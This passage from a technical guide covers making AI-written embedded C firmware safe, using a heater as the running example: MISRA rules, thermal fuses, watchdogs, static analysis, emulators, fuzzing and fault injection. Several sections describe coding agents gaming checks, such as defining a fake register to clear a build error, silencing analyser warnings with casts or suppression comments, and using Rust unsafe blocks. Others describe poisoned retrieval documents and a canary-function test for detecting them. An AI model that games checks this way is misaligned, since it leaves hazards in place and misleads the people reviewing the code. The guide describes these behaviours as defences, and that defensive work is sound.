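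The MISRA C:2025 rules hold AI-written code to the same standard as human-written code, according to *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges* (Rozenau, 2025). AI does not get the exemption from some advisory rules that diagram-based generators have. DEVOPSdigest's *Parasoft Expedites Support for New MISRA C:2025 Compliance Standard* gives the same account, but both come from Parasoft, which sells tools for checking these rules, so they count as one source.

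The distinction makes sense because some rules exist to help readers, for example by keeping them from confusing the letter l with the digit 1. eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C* describes autogenerated code as code that no human reads or modifies, but people do need to read an agent's code.

### Hardware that works when the software is wrong

Even thorough verification will miss some faults, so the design should limit the harm they can cause. The heater's most valuable safeguard is a thermal fuse, a cheap part that permanently breaks the circuit when it gets too hot. The heater's current runs through the fuse, so once it opens, the heater stays off whatever the software does. A 77 °C fuse would cut the power in the case of the earlier scaling error, which let the heater reach 80 °C. It would also protect against a transistor that has failed in the "on" state,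 which software cannot switch off.

The fuse must sit near the hottest point. It responds with a delay, so the team should measure the peak temperature with the heater held on and covered.

Limiting the power can remove the hazard. If each watt eventually warms the surface by 2 °C, a 20 W heater left on in a 20 °C room levels off at 60 °C, and a 50 W heater at 120 °C. Bedding traps heat and raises both temperatures, so the calculation should assume the covering that traps the most heat. A current limit stops a jammed motor from overheating, but not a heater that draws its normal current for too long.

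Good hardware can also reduce the demands on the software. ISO 26262 lets a team split a level C requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, one at level B and one at level A. IEC 62304 lets a team count safeguards outside the software when it chooses the software's safety class.

### Protecting memory and restarting stuck software

A memory protection unit blocks a task from using addresses outside its permitted ranges. On the heater, it can stop the telemetry task from overwriting the temperature limit or reaching the pin registers. This works only if the task runs without permission to change the unit's settings, and running it that way may need extra configuration in the RTOS.

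The unit also has limits:

- It controls addresses, not individual bits. One register switches many pins, so a task that may switch an indicator light through that register can also switch the heater.
- On most microcontrollers it doesn't check DMA. Sending telemetry only reads memory, but a DMA transfer that receives data could still overwrite anything.
- It reports a violation by running a fault handler. Default handlers often loop forever, which would leave the heater pin as it was. The team's handler should switch the heater off and then reset the chip.

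A watchdog covers code that gets stuck, but not if a timer interrupt restarts it, as in the earlier example. In a sound version, every task has to report:

```c
#include <stdint.h>
enum { CUTOFF, CONTROL, TELEMETRY, TASKS };
static volatile uint8_t alive[TASKS];  /* each task sets its own entry */

void supervisor(void) {                /* lowest priority, every 100 ms */
    for (int i = 0; i < TASKS; i++)
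        if (!alive[i]) return;         /* a task is late: no restart */
    for (int i = 0; i < TASKS; i++)
        alive[i] = 0;
    watchdog_restart();
}
```

Each task has its own entry, which avoids the kind of race that lost the stop request earlier. The supervisor has the lowest priority, so a task that takes all the processor's time also prevents the restart.

With a watchdog period of 250 ms, the reset comes at most about 350 ms after the cut-off task stops. In the worst case, the task reports just after the supervisor has cleared the entries and then stops. The supervisor's next check, 100 ms later, finds that report and restarts the countdown. A heater barely warms in 350 ms, but a motor might need a shorter watchdog period.

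The cut-off task should report to the watchdog only after it has checked a fresh sensor reading. If it reported at the start of each cycle, the watchdog would not time out even if the task was using a reading taken before a wire broke.

The nRF52840's hardware can do part of this work. Its watchdog has eight reload registers, and the countdown restarts only after the program has written to every register that the team enabled. A watchdog reset also disconnects pin 13, so the board's resistor must again hold the heater off. The firmware should count these resets and, if the fault keeps returning, leave the heater off after a few.

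### Safer updates

An update can repair a defect or deliver one to every customer. A safe design keeps two copies of the firmware:

1. The device writes the new version to a spare area while the old one remains intact.
2. A small start-up program, the bootloader, checks the new version's digital signature, which shows that it came from the maker and that nobody has altered it.
3. The bootloader starts the new version on trial.
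4. The new version tests itself and marks itself as good. If it crashes or resets first, the bootloader returns to the old version.

Two copies of the heater's 256-kilobyte program need 512 kilobytes, about half of the nRF52840's flash memory. The self-test should include the sensor and the cut-off, because a program can start normally even if a safety function is broken. The device should also refuse old versions with known security holes, but it must not block the previous version until the new one has passed its test.

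A signature doesn't show that the code is correct. Samsung's accidental refrigerator update could have carried a valid signature, and so could a faulty program written by an agent with access to the signing key. A person should therefore control that key.

Staged release limits the harm from faults that pass all these checks. The maker sends the update to perhaps 1% of devices, waits, and then sends it to more. CrowdStrike's update crashed 8.5 million computers, and a first stage of 1% would have cut that to around 85,000.

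The stage must also include enough devices and last long enough to reveal a fault. The race condition that appears once in 28 hours would occur about 86 times a day across 100 heaters, but the maker would learn of it only if the heaters could detect and report it. A one-week stage would miss flash memory that wears out after 59 days.

### When the safeguard has the same error

A second check adds less protection if it can fail for the same reason as the first. For example, an agent might misread the sensor's datasheet and use the wrong scale in the heater control code. If the same agent then writes a separate conversion for the cut-off from the same notes, it may well repeat the mistake. Both checks would then use the same wrong temperature, even though they look independent in the code.

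Suppose the heater control and the cut-off each have a 1 in 100 chance of containing a dangerous fault. If the faults are independent, both parts are faulty in 1 case in 10,000. If a tenth of the faults are common to both, both parts are faulty in about 1 case in 900, roughly eleven times as often.

Using a different model to write the cut-off may help, but both models were probably trained on much of the same public code, and even the separately written programs that Butler and Finelli discuss often failed together. A different kind of safeguard, such as a thermal fuse, offers better protection because it doesn't use the sensor, the datasheet notes or the processor.

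An error in the specification can undermine both the firmware and the fuse. If nearby plastic softens at 65 °C and the specification omits this, a 77 °C fuse will open too late to protect it, and a cut-off test that correctly follows the specification will not reveal the problem. Someone should therefore derive the safeguard's limits from the hazard list and the physical materials, then check them on a finished heater with a separate thermometer.

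### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most products with software that can connect to another device or a network. It would probably cover the heater because of the serial link. Separate rules apply to medical devices, cars and certified aircraft equipment.

Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. From 11 December 2027, when the main duties begin, makers must assess cybersecurity risks, ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and document the software components. They must also handle vulnerabilities, including through security updates, for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.

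The new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies through national laws to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The maker can also be liable for a defect that a later update introduces, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

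Courts can order a maker to disclose relevant evidence, and they presume a defect if the maker does not. The hazard list, requirements and test results may therefore be needed as evidence years after release. Neither law makes an exception for AI-written code.

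## Supplying hardware facts and checking the source code

Many of the heater's possible faults start with a mistake about the hardware, such as a wrong pin number or sensor step size. A model that lacks these facts will often guess them. A team can prevent some of these faults by supplying the facts before the model writes any code, and can catch others by checking the source code before running it.

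### What to give the model

| Material | Example for the heater | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Pin table | Pin 13 drives the heater, and high means on | Wrong pin, inverted polarity |
| Datasheet section for the exact part | The sensor's steps of 1/128 °C | Another sensor's scaling formula |
| Errata | Known faults of this chip revision | Code that follows the datasheet but fails on the chip |
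| Devicetree file | Bus addresses, pins and their polarity | Names and addresses that don't match the board |
| Existing driver library | The vendor's I2C functions | A new driver with new faults |

Code from the same project also helps. Huang and colleagues varied the context given to models for writing or completing functions, and the code immediately around the missing part gave the most consistent benefit.

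Zephyr and Linux can read facts about a board from a devicetree, a text file that lists the hardware and its connections. On the board whose transistor inverts the signal, the heater's entry would contain this line:

```
gpios = <&gpio0 13 GPIO_ACTIVE_LOW>;
```

The last word means that a low level switches the heater on. When the program sets the heater to "on", Zephyr drives the pin low. Because the polarity is set in one place, nobody can repeat the earlier partial repair, which fixed heater control but left the stop button turning the heater on. A wrong flag would show up in the first test on the board.

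### Register names from the chip's own description

Most makers of Arm-based microcontrollers publish a machine-readable file, usually in a format called SVD, that gives the address of every register and the position of every field in it. A tool can turn this file into a C header, so the model writes names instead of addresses. Here are three faulty attempts to switch the heater on with Nordic's header:

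```c
NRF_P0->OUTON  = 1u << 13;   /* no such register: build error */
NRF_P0->OUTSET = 1u << 12;   /* real register, wrong pin: builds */
NRF_P0->OUTCLR = 1u << 13;   /* real register, wrong effect: builds */
```

The compiler rejects the first line because the header has no `OUTON`. It accepts the others because both registers exist and, in C, any 32-bit number can go into either. Named bit masks make the second mistake easier to see, but the compiler accepts the mask for either pin 12 or pin 13.

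An agent can also defeat this check by responding to the build error with its own definition of `OUTON` at a guessed address. To catch this, the team should keep generated headers read-only and search new code for raw addresses. Description files also contain mistakes, so the team should correct the file when the datasheet or errata contradict it.

### How much prepared notes help

Li and colleagues used IoT-SkillsBench, the source of the Arduino and Zephyr results mentioned earlier, to measure the effect of prepared instructions. The benchmark includes the same 42 tasks for each of three combinations of board and framework. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each program in one pass, without seeing compiler errors. People then spent about 100 hours loading the programs onto physical boards and judging what they did.

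The model worked without notes, with notes that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written from memory, or with short notes by human experts. These are the tasks that passed at the first attempt:

| Framework | No notes | Model-written notes | Expert notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arduino | 37 of 42 | 39 of 42 | 41 of 42 |
| ESP-IDF | 26 of 42 | 26 of 42 | 40 of 42 |
| Zephyr | 24 of 42 | 19 of 42 | 39 of 42 |
| All | 87 of 126 | 84 of 126 | 120 of 126 |

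Without notes, 28 of the 39 failing programs compiled but then misbehaved on the board. With expert notes, every program compiled, but six still failed on the board. Hardware tests are therefore just as necessary when the notes are good.

The expert notes were also shorter. With them, the model's input was 650 to 2,900 tokens (word fragments) per task, compared with 8,500 to 9,500 with the model-written notes. Each expert note covered one peripheral or framework and focused on known mistakes.

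Before writing, though, the experts saw the model's failed programs and error logs for these tasks, so the gain on an unfamiliar task would probably be smaller. A team can still copy the method by adding a line to its notes whenever a test on the board exposes a wrong assumption.

### Harmful reference documents

Many coding tools search a collection of documents and add the best matches to the model's input, so a flawed example in the collection can spread into new code. Qin, Chen and Mao (2025) warn that malicious code planted in such a collection can cause a model to write insecure programs. An old application note with a missing length check could have the same effect, even if nobody intended harm.

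Murray Dunne's University of Waterloo thesis, *Mitigating Risks to Dependability from Vibe-Coding C for Embedded Systems*, proposes a test for this, which he calls canary functions:

1. The team picks a few functions in its own code that have good tests.
2. It adds the new document to the collection.
3. The model writes those functions again, now with the new document available.
4. The team repeats the tests. If a new weakness appears, the document is suspect.

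The function that reads commands from the serial link would be a good canary for the heater. If a new document leads the model to drop the length check, a test with an overlong command will fail. According to the University of Waterloo's announcement of Dunne's thesis defence, *Mitigating Risks to Dependability from Vibe-Coding Embedded Systems* (2025), the method detects poisoned documents effectively.

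A canary detects only documents that affect the chosen functions, so a canary for serial commands would miss a bad example about flash memory. If a model already omits the length check in one of every ten runs, a single bad result after adding a document is weak evidence that the document caused it. The team needs to compare several runs with and without the document.

### Compiler warnings

Warnings are the cheapest source check, because the compiler is already there. Gcc's usual "strict" settings, `-Wall -Wextra`, are less strict than their names suggest. They accept this version of heater control:

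```c
uint32_t limit   = 60u;
int32_t  reading = 65;

if ((limit - reading) > 0u) {   /* any room left below the limit? */
    heater_on();
}
```

The subtraction should give −5, but C first converts the signed reading to an unsigned number, so the result is 4,294,967,291 and the heater stays on above its limit. GCC warns about the conversion only if `-Wsign-conversion` is also set. Adding `-Werror` makes the build fail on any warning, so an agent can't leave one behind.

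In *Finding 709 Defects in 258 Projects*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran gcc 11.4 with strict warnings on short programs that each contained a known kind of defect. The compiler reported only 21% of these kinds and missed use-after-free errors, though newer versions report some of them. They also surveyed 25 developers of open-source embedded software. Of these, 20 said they used static analysis tools, but most of those 20 meant compiler warnings.

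### Three MISRA C rules in the heater code

MISRA C restricts C to a subset that is easier to check. SciTools' *MISRA C 2025* lists 223 rules in the current edition. A program must follow every mandatory rule and may depart from a required rule only with a written justification. Advisory rules are recommendations.

Rule 10.4 forbids arithmetic that mixes signed and unsigned numbers, so a MISRA checker would report the subtraction above.

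Rule 17.7 says that a program must use the value a function returns. This line breaks it:

```c
i2c_read(SENSOR, &raw);   /* returns 0 if the read succeeded */
```

If the sensor's wire breaks, the code ignores the error that `i2c_read` returns, and the cut-off check keeps using the last good reading, as in the earlier example.

Under Rule 15.5, a function should have a single exit, at its end. The watchdog supervisor shown earlier breaks this rule by returning as soon as it finds a late task, but it works correctly. According to Qt's *MISRA C:2025*, the rule no longer applies by default in MISRA C:2025, although IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 still encourage the practice.

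Some MISRA violations are unavoidable in firmware. The heater's first register definitions convert a number to a pointer, which an advisory rule discourages, but a program has to do this somewhere to reach the hardware. MISRA publishes ready-made permits for such cases, so a team doesn't have to write a new justification for each one.

### How well AI-written code follows MISRA

The study closest to firmware is a small one. Öztop (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*, asked six AI tools in December 2025 for fully compliant C. One task was a checksum, and the other was an encoder that marks where messages end on a serial link. Each tool wrote each program three times, and a commercial checker, PC-lint Plus, counted violations of MISRA C:2012:

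| Tool | Checksum: violations per file | Encoder: violations per file | Encoder: worked at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini | 0.3 | 3.0 | 2 of 3 |
| ChatGPT | 1.0 | 5.3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek | 1.3 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2.0 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.7 | 15.3 | 2 of 3 |

Claude's encoders had the fewest violations but failed most often, so having few violations does not mean that a program works. However, three files per cell are too few to rank the tools. ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot also wrote an unrequested decoder, so their output had more code that could contain errors.

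The total of 155 violations in the 36 files overstates the danger, because 73 of them broke the single-exit rule, which MISRA has since relaxed. Only three concerned pointer arithmetic that could produce an invalid address, and those matter far more than the 73.

An earlier test gave worse results. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked five free chatbots, including ChatGPT (GPT-4o), to write one compliant C++ program each. The programs were 52 to 69 lines long and contained 13 to 67 violations of MISRA C++:2008. Some violations were trivial, and 12 of ChatGPT's 18 came from a single line of test data.

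Telling a model which MISRA rules it tends to break considerably reduces its violations. *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* tested four models on 26 C++ tasks, with 20 runs under each condition. The models initially produced 23 to 29 violations per thousand lines. Giving each model a list of its three, five or ten most frequent violations cut this rate by 44% to 83%, and GPT-5 and o3 reached about four per thousand. In two of the conditions, however, significantly fewer programs passed their functional tests.

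Models can also correct existing code. *Agentic AI for a Zero-Accident Future*, by Koide, Mochimaru and Sawai, reports that Woven by Toyota, the carmaker's software company, automatically corrected about 80% of violations in a trial. This is the company's own figure for an early project.

The three studies with measurements used models from 2024 and 2025, and current models probably do better. A team can easily test this by running its own checker on a few dozen functions written by the model it uses.

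### Static analysis by abstract interpretation

The most thorough automatic source check asks what values each variable could ever hold. Abstract interpretation does this by calculating with ranges instead of single values. Suppose the heater corrects each reading with a small table:

```c
static const int16_t offset[8] = { 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 };

int32_t corrected(uint16_t raw) {
    return (int32_t)raw + offset[raw >> 12];
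}
```

The analyser starts with the full range of `raw`, 0 to 65,535. Shifting right by 12 places divides by 4,096, so the index can range from 0 to 15. The table has only entries 0 to 7, so the analyser reports a possible read past its end.

The analyser's report can be correct even if the datasheet says that this sensor never returns more than 32,767, which would keep the index at 7 or below. If the sensor loses power during a transfer, the bus lines rest high and the remaining bits read as 1. `raw` can then be 65,535, and the program reads memory beyond the table. A range check before the lookup handles the failed sensor and lets the analyser narrow the index to 0 to 7, so it no longer reports the error.

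An analyser is "sound" if it never misses an error of the kinds it covers, provided its assumptions about the hardware and the rest of the program are right. Frama-C's Eva and IKOS are both sound analysers. Such tools raise false alarms because the ranges they calculate for values are often wider than the real ones. They also don't check whether the code does what the programmer intended. Dividing a reading by 256 instead of 128 keeps every value in range, so they would not report the scaling error that heated the device to 80 °C.

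This check is especially important for AI-written C that handles memory directly. Dunne's thesis found that models do poorly at such tasks, and that their faults include buffer overflows and out-of-bounds writes. It adds that existing C benchmarks understate the difficulty, and offers a new set of tasks, EmbedEvalC. Abtahi and Azim, summarising earlier work by Dunne and Fischmeister, report that models often left boundary checks out of code that reads network messages.

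### False alarms and missed defects

Many popular analysers look for known patterns of error and are not sound, meaning that they miss some errors. Shen and colleagues ran one of these, CodeQL, on 151 open-source embedded projects and found 709 real defects in 97 of them, including a use-after-free in a light-sensor driver. In the projects where they checked every report, 34% were false alarms, mostly from a few rules.

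CodeQL found only 12% of the defects in Juliet, a standard collection of C and C++ programs with planted defects. Firmware is even harder for such tools to analyse, because interrupt handlers and the main code communicate through shared variables, which the tools can't easily trace. CodeQL also takes work to set up. Its automatic build failed on 71% of the original 258 projects, and writing a build script by hand, when that worked, took 45 to 60 minutes per project. Only 4% of the 258 used an advanced analyser in their automated builds, compared with 19% of leading open-source projects in general.

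*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tested whether models could sort real bug reports from false ones, using 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. Every model dismissed some real bugs when it made the final decision.

Results were better when the model collected the relevant code and built a small test program around it, and Frama-C's Eva then determined whether the error was possible there. This removed 49% to 64% of the false alarms, depending on the model, and missed none of the 40 bugs. With so few bugs, that result is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7%.

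### Silenced warnings

Analyser reports help models repair faulty code. *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2026) found that four older open models were very poor at spotting faults in C unaided, but repaired 89% of the safety problems once an analyser had described them. *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code* (Sriram, Pradhan and Saha, 2026) used two analysers and a store of past repairs. Across 5,000 tasks, the share of one small model's programs with security defects fell from 49% to 19%.

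The danger is that "no warnings" becomes the goal. Both of these changes satisfy the checker and leave the heater as dangerous as before:

```c
if ((limit - (uint32_t)reading) > 0u) { heater_on(); }
(void)i2c_read(SENSOR, &raw);
```

The first makes the conversion explicit, so signed and unsigned numbers are no longer mixed, but the result is still 4,294,967,291. The second signals to the checker that the programmer meant to ignore the error. Fixing the bugs requires comparing two signed numbers and, when a read fails, switching the heater off and keeping it off.

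A special comment can do the same with less effort. *CodeCureAgent* (2025), a system that repairs warnings in Java, suppresses those it classifies as false alarms. In the analyser it uses, such a comment hides every warning on its line, including ones nobody has considered.

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) shows that a lack of analyser warnings can be a misleading sign of security. It compared four ways of using an analyser to guide three models on general-purpose code. All 12 combinations significantly raised the share of working programs with no warnings, by 12 to 48 percentage points, but an independent security check found a significant improvement in only two. Models also tended to act on false alarms, whereas human developers often ignore them and leave correct code unchanged.

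A team can make it harder for the agent to silence warnings by denying it permission to change the analyser's settings and having a person approve each new suppression comment, cast to `void`, or cast between signed and unsigned types. Keeping one analyser that the agent can't access also gives the team a result that the agent hasn't tailored its code to pass.

### Rust and Ada

A stricter language prevents some of these faults. In ordinary Rust, the compiler lets either one part of a program change a piece of data or several parts read it, but not both at once. This rules out use-after-free errors and unprotected sharing between an interrupt handler and the main code. The plain `stop_pressed` flag from earlier, which worked only in the debug build, would not compile.

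Other faults remain possible. This Rust code compiles, and it loses a stop request exactly as the C version did:

```rust
fn clear_sensor_fault() {
    let old = FAULTS.load(SeqCst);
    FAULTS.store(old & !SENSOR, SeqCst);
}
```

The read and the write are each safe, but an interrupt can still come between them. The correct version uses one indivisible operation, `fetch_and`.

Array errors stop normal execution with a "panic" instead of silently corrupting memory. Firmware has to define what a panic does. A widely used library, `panic-halt`, loops forever, which would leave a heater on until the watchdog reset the chip.

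In Rust, writing to a raw hardware address requires an `unsafe` block, in which the programmer takes over some of the compiler's checks. Libraries generated from SVD files hide most of these blocks and reject a field that belongs to another register, but they don't include the board's wiring, such as the heater being on pin 13. DMA also changes memory in ways the compiler can't track, so a driver has to guard the buffer itself. Since an agent may use `unsafe` to get past a compiler error, a team can forbid it everywhere except in a few files that people review.

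Ada lets programmers define their own number types, each with a limited range. If raw readings and degrees have separate types, a program that omits the conversion between them doesn't compile, though one that divides by the wrong constant still does. A value outside the declared range raises an error when the program runs. Programmers can also describe a register's layout bit by bit in Ada, but they must supply the right layout and address. SPARK, a restricted form of Ada, adds tools that detect uninitialised variables and can prove that range errors never occur.

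There is little evidence about AI-written firmware in these languages. EmbedGym and IoT-SkillsBench use C and C++ frameworks, so their pass rates don't apply here. CRUST-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, measures translation from C to Rust using 100 ordinary C projects with tests and hand-written Rust interfaces. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, translated only 15 successfully in a single attempt. Newer models would surely do better, but the benchmark's tests don't cover interrupts or deadlines.

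Changing language has other drawbacks. Chip makers mostly supply their libraries in C, and Rust code that calls them needs `unsafe` blocks at the boundary. Engineers who can review Rust firmware are scarcer, because Rust is used in a small minority of new embedded projects in 2026, according to the consultancy Beningo Embedded Group. Models were probably trained on less Rust firmware too, and limited training data made them perform worse with Zephyr. The case for Rust or Ada is therefore strongest for new code that handles memory or shares data with interrupts. Translating a cut-off check that already works in C would gain little and would discard its record of failure-free hours.

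## Testing on emulators and real hardware

Source checks can't show whether pin 13 actually goes low when the heater overheats. For that, somebody has to run the program. Faster tests are usually less realistic, so teams tend to start on an ordinary computer and work towards the finished board:

| Stage | What runs | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Single functions on the developer's computer, with variables in place of registers | Wrong formulas, limits and error handling | Wrong register addresses, real timing |
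| Emulator | The device's own binary, with simulated hardware | Wrong registers or polarity, wrong responses to changing inputs | Whatever the simulation leaves out |
| Fuzzing | Usually the same binary, with huge numbers of altered inputs | Crashes and hangs that nobody thought to test for | Wrong behaviour that doesn't crash |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | The binary on the real board | Wiring, electrical and timing faults | Faults that need rare conditions |
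| Fault injection | The board, with deliberate failures | Whether the safeguards work | Failures nobody thought to cause |
| Soak test | Several boards for days or weeks | Memory leaks, counter overflows, some rare races | Failures too rare to occur during the test |

Four events are worth following through these stages for the heater:

| Event | Unit test | Emulator | Real board |
|---|---|---|---|
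| Temperature passes the 60 °C cut-off | Call the check with 59, 60 and 61 °C | Step the simulated sensor from 55 to 65 °C | Warm the sensor and measure the heater's current |
| Sensor comes loose mid-read | Make a fake `i2c_read` return an error | Make the simulated sensor stop answering partway | Open the data wire with an electronic switch |
| Someone presses stop during start-up | Call the handler before `heater_init` | Press the simulated button at hundreds of different instants | Close the button's contacts with a relay at power-on |
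| Supply voltage dips | Not possible | Rarely possible | Lower a programmable supply for a few milliseconds |

### Unit tests with simulated registers

On an ordinary computer, a write to address `0x5000050C` would normally crash the test program. A test build therefore replaces the registers with variables:

```c
#ifdef UNIT_TEST
uint32_t OUTSET, OUTCLR, DIRSET;
#else
/* the real register addresses go here */
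#endif

void test_cutoff(void) {
    OUTCLR = 0;
    cutoff_check(61);
    assert(OUTCLR == HEATER);   /* the code asked for "off" */
}
```

Such tests take microseconds, so a computer can try all 65,536 possible sensor values in well under a second.

A variable imitates a register poorly, though. If `cutoff_check` switched the heater off and then on again by mistake, `OUTCLR` would still hold the expected value and the test would pass. A better stand-in tracks the pin's state, setting it high after each write to `OUTSET` and low after each write to `OUTCLR`. Even then, the test build never uses the real addresses, so every unit test would still pass if someone had swapped them.

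### How an emulator models hardware

An emulator carries out the device's machine instructions one at a time. When an instruction uses a peripheral's address, the emulator calls a model of that peripheral. Switching on the heater takes four steps:

1. The firmware writes the bit for pin 13 to `0x50000508`.
2. The emulator recognises the address as `OUTSET` and passes the value to its model of the pins.
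3. The model sets pin 13 high.
4. A circuit model, if there is one, works out the resulting voltages.

A sensor model on the simulated I2C bus turns a simulated temperature into the bytes that the real part would send. In EmbedGym, Zhao and colleagues connect 41 peripheral models to three emulators through a common interface. A circuit simulator recalculates the voltages whenever a pin, knob or button changes, which can expose a floating input.

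Tests must also control timing carefully. EmbedGym pauses the emulated processor at each scheduled event, changes an input or checks an output, and then continues. The older EmbedAgent benchmark used the host computer's clock and had to hold every state for two seconds to hide delays, which is far too coarse for testing a cut-off that must act within 10 ms.

A test of the temperature step might look like this:

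```
    0 ms   set the sensor to 55 °C
  900 ms   check that pin 13 is high
1,000 ms   set the sensor to 65 °C
1,110 ms   check that pin 13 is low, and stays low for a second
```

The sensor measures ten times a second, so the firmware may wait 100 ms for a new reading and then has 10 ms to respond. At the normal target of 40 °C, heater control would already have switched the heater off, so pin 13 would be low even without the cut-off. The test therefore needs a build in which heater control always commands the heater on. The last check covers a whole second because heater control runs every 10 ms and might switch the heater back on.

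### When the emulator and the board disagree

An emulator model written from a datasheet leaves out whatever the datasheet leaves out. The cloned compass chip described earlier tolerated more than its datasheet allowed, so faulty code appeared to work on the board. A clone can also be stricter. If it needs 20 ms to start up and the original needs 5 ms, code that waits 10 ms will pass in emulation and fail on the board.

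The microcontroller can have undocumented behaviour too. Suppose its I2C unit sometimes sets the ready flag just before the new byte arrives. If the manual doesn't mention this, the emulator will probably update the flag and the byte together, so it will always return the new byte, while the board occasionally returns the old one.

Zhao and colleagues reduced this risk by running existing driver libraries, unmodified, against each new model. Those drivers already worked on real parts, so a failure suggested that the model was wrong. Models checked this way still can't reproduce the quirks of every clone, and the study found a close match between emulator and boards using only 60 programs. A manufacturer should test several units from each supplier it plans to use. When a board and the emulator behave differently, engineers should find the cause and add it to the model so that later tests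 include it.

### How fuzzers infer what a register does

A fuzzer runs a program many times with altered inputs and keeps the inputs that reach new code. This works best at thousands of runs a second, which favours emulators over boards. But accurately modelling every peripheral in an emulator takes a long time, so researchers have looked for ways to avoid it.

Feng, Mera and Lu (2019), in *P2IM*, infer a register's purpose from how the firmware uses it:

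- If the firmware reads a register, changes some bits and writes it back, it is probably a control register. The emulator returns whatever the firmware last wrote.
- If the firmware reads a register and then tests the value, it is probably a status register. The emulator has to find a value that lets the program continue.
- If the firmware reads a register only after checking a status flag, it is probably a data register. The fuzzer supplies its contents.

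P2IM tries 33 values for a status register: zero, and each of the 32 bits set alone. It runs a copy of the program with each value until the current function ends, then chooses among the values that let the program continue. In the heater's loop `while (!(I2C_STATUS & READY)) { }`, only the value with the ready bit set lets the program exit the loop.

Scharnowski, Bars and colleagues (2022), in *Fuzzware*, analyse the code more closely. Their tool treats the register's value as an unknown and follows it through the next few instructions, a technique called symbolic execution. It then picks one of five models:

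| Model | How the firmware uses the value | Example | Least the fuzzer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Only one value lets the program continue | Waiting for a ready flag | Nothing |
| Passthrough | The value doesn't affect the program's decisions | Reading settings in order to write them back | Nothing |
| Bitextract | Only some bits matter | One character in a 32-bit register | 8 bits |
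| Set | The program chooses between a few cases | A status code with four outcomes | 2 bits |
| Identity | Any bit may matter | A full 32-bit measurement | 32 bits |

Fuzzware's models keep the fuzzer from altering bits that the program ignores. In one example, a function reads 12 bytes from registers to receive a single character, and only one of those bytes matters. In tests, the models removed up to 95.5% of the input, and Fuzzware reached up to 3.25 times as much code as earlier tools. It also found 15 new bugs.

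Both methods supply a value that ends the sensor wait, so they would never reveal that the loop lacks a time limit. They also detect mainly crashes, so they could miss a heater stuck on at 80 °C. A test build can expose this fault by deliberately crashing the program if the heater is still on 10 ms after a reading above 60 °C. The fuzzer can then search for inputs that break this safety rule.

### How well firmware fuzzing works

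Feng and colleagues reported that P2IM ran 79% of 70 sample programs, and that all but two of the crashes and hangs it found also occurred on real hardware. Results were worse in a much larger test by Li, Wang and Zhou (*SoK*, 2026), who collected 4,571 firmware images for Arm Cortex-M chips, mostly from real products. At least one tool could fuzz 1,580 of them (34.5%), but after an hour the fuzzers had reached only about 10% of the code on average. P2IM failed on all 2,468 images it was tested on, partly because its emulator supports few chips.

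Many of the reported crashes were false. Li, Wang and Zhou sampled 100 crashes, and an automatic tool suggested a cause for 98 of them. They checked those 98 by hand and found that inaccurate emulation had caused every one. In one image, the emulator raised an interrupt before the firmware had set up the peripheral that triggers it, so the handler followed an uninitialised pointer. On the real chip, that interrupt could not have occurred at that point.

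Developers should get better results with their own firmware because they know its memory map. The study used finished binaries without source code or a memory map, and wrong memory maps caused about 70% of Fuzzware's crash reports. False interrupts and wrong register values would remain, so an engineer should reproduce a crash on a board before asking an agent to fix it. Otherwise the agent may change correct code to suit a faulty emulator.

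More accurate peripheral models help fuzzers reach code that depends on a sequence of hardware events. In *Reactive Peripheral Modeling for Faithful Firmware Rehosting*, Wang, Hofhammer and colleagues (2026) write rules from the chip's manual, each with an event, a condition and an action. For the heater's telemetry, the event might be DMA sending the last byte, and the condition that the firmware has enabled the matching interrupt. The model then sets the "finished" flag and raises the interrupt.

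On 18 Bluetooth programs, this approach reached more than 2.6 times as much code as earlier tools and found five new vulnerabilities, all of which appear only after two devices connect. Adapting the rules to a milling-machine controller took about four hours of manual work, which is little for a product that will use the same chip for years.

### Hardware-in-the-loop tests

A test rig for the heater needs a programmable power supply, a relay across the stop button, a way to control the sensor's temperature and a meter for the heater's current. Measuring the current is more important than measuring the voltage on pin 13, because a transistor can fail or invert the signal. Early tests should use a low-power load with a thermal fuse, since the cut-off may not work yet.

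A physical rig can reuse the emulator's tests. Zhao and colleagues point out that a rig with the same `set`, `do` and `read` commands could replace EmbedGym without changes to the agent. Running the same test on both also shows where the emulator is wrong.

García-Carrasco and colleagues list several effects that only real hardware can fully reveal, including irregular sensor timing, watchdog behaviour and brief disturbances at start-up. A test rig must record from the moment the power comes on to catch a start-up pulse on a heater pin.

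### Fault injection

Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose to see how the device responds. The exact moment can matter. Suppose the sensor's data wire breaks during a two-byte reading at 38 °C. The missing bits read as 1, so the result depends on when the break occurs:

| Moment of the break | Value received | Temperature after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first data byte | `0xFFFF`, which is −1 as a signed number | 0 °C |
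| Between the two bytes | `0x13FF` | 39 °C |
| After both bytes | `0x1300` | 38 °C |

In the worst case, the last reading before the break is 0 °C. If the firmware ignores the errors that follow, it will keep using that value and heat without stopping. A range check won't help, because 0 °C is a possible room temperature. The firmware should reject a sudden 38-degree drop and switch the heater off when fresh readings stop.

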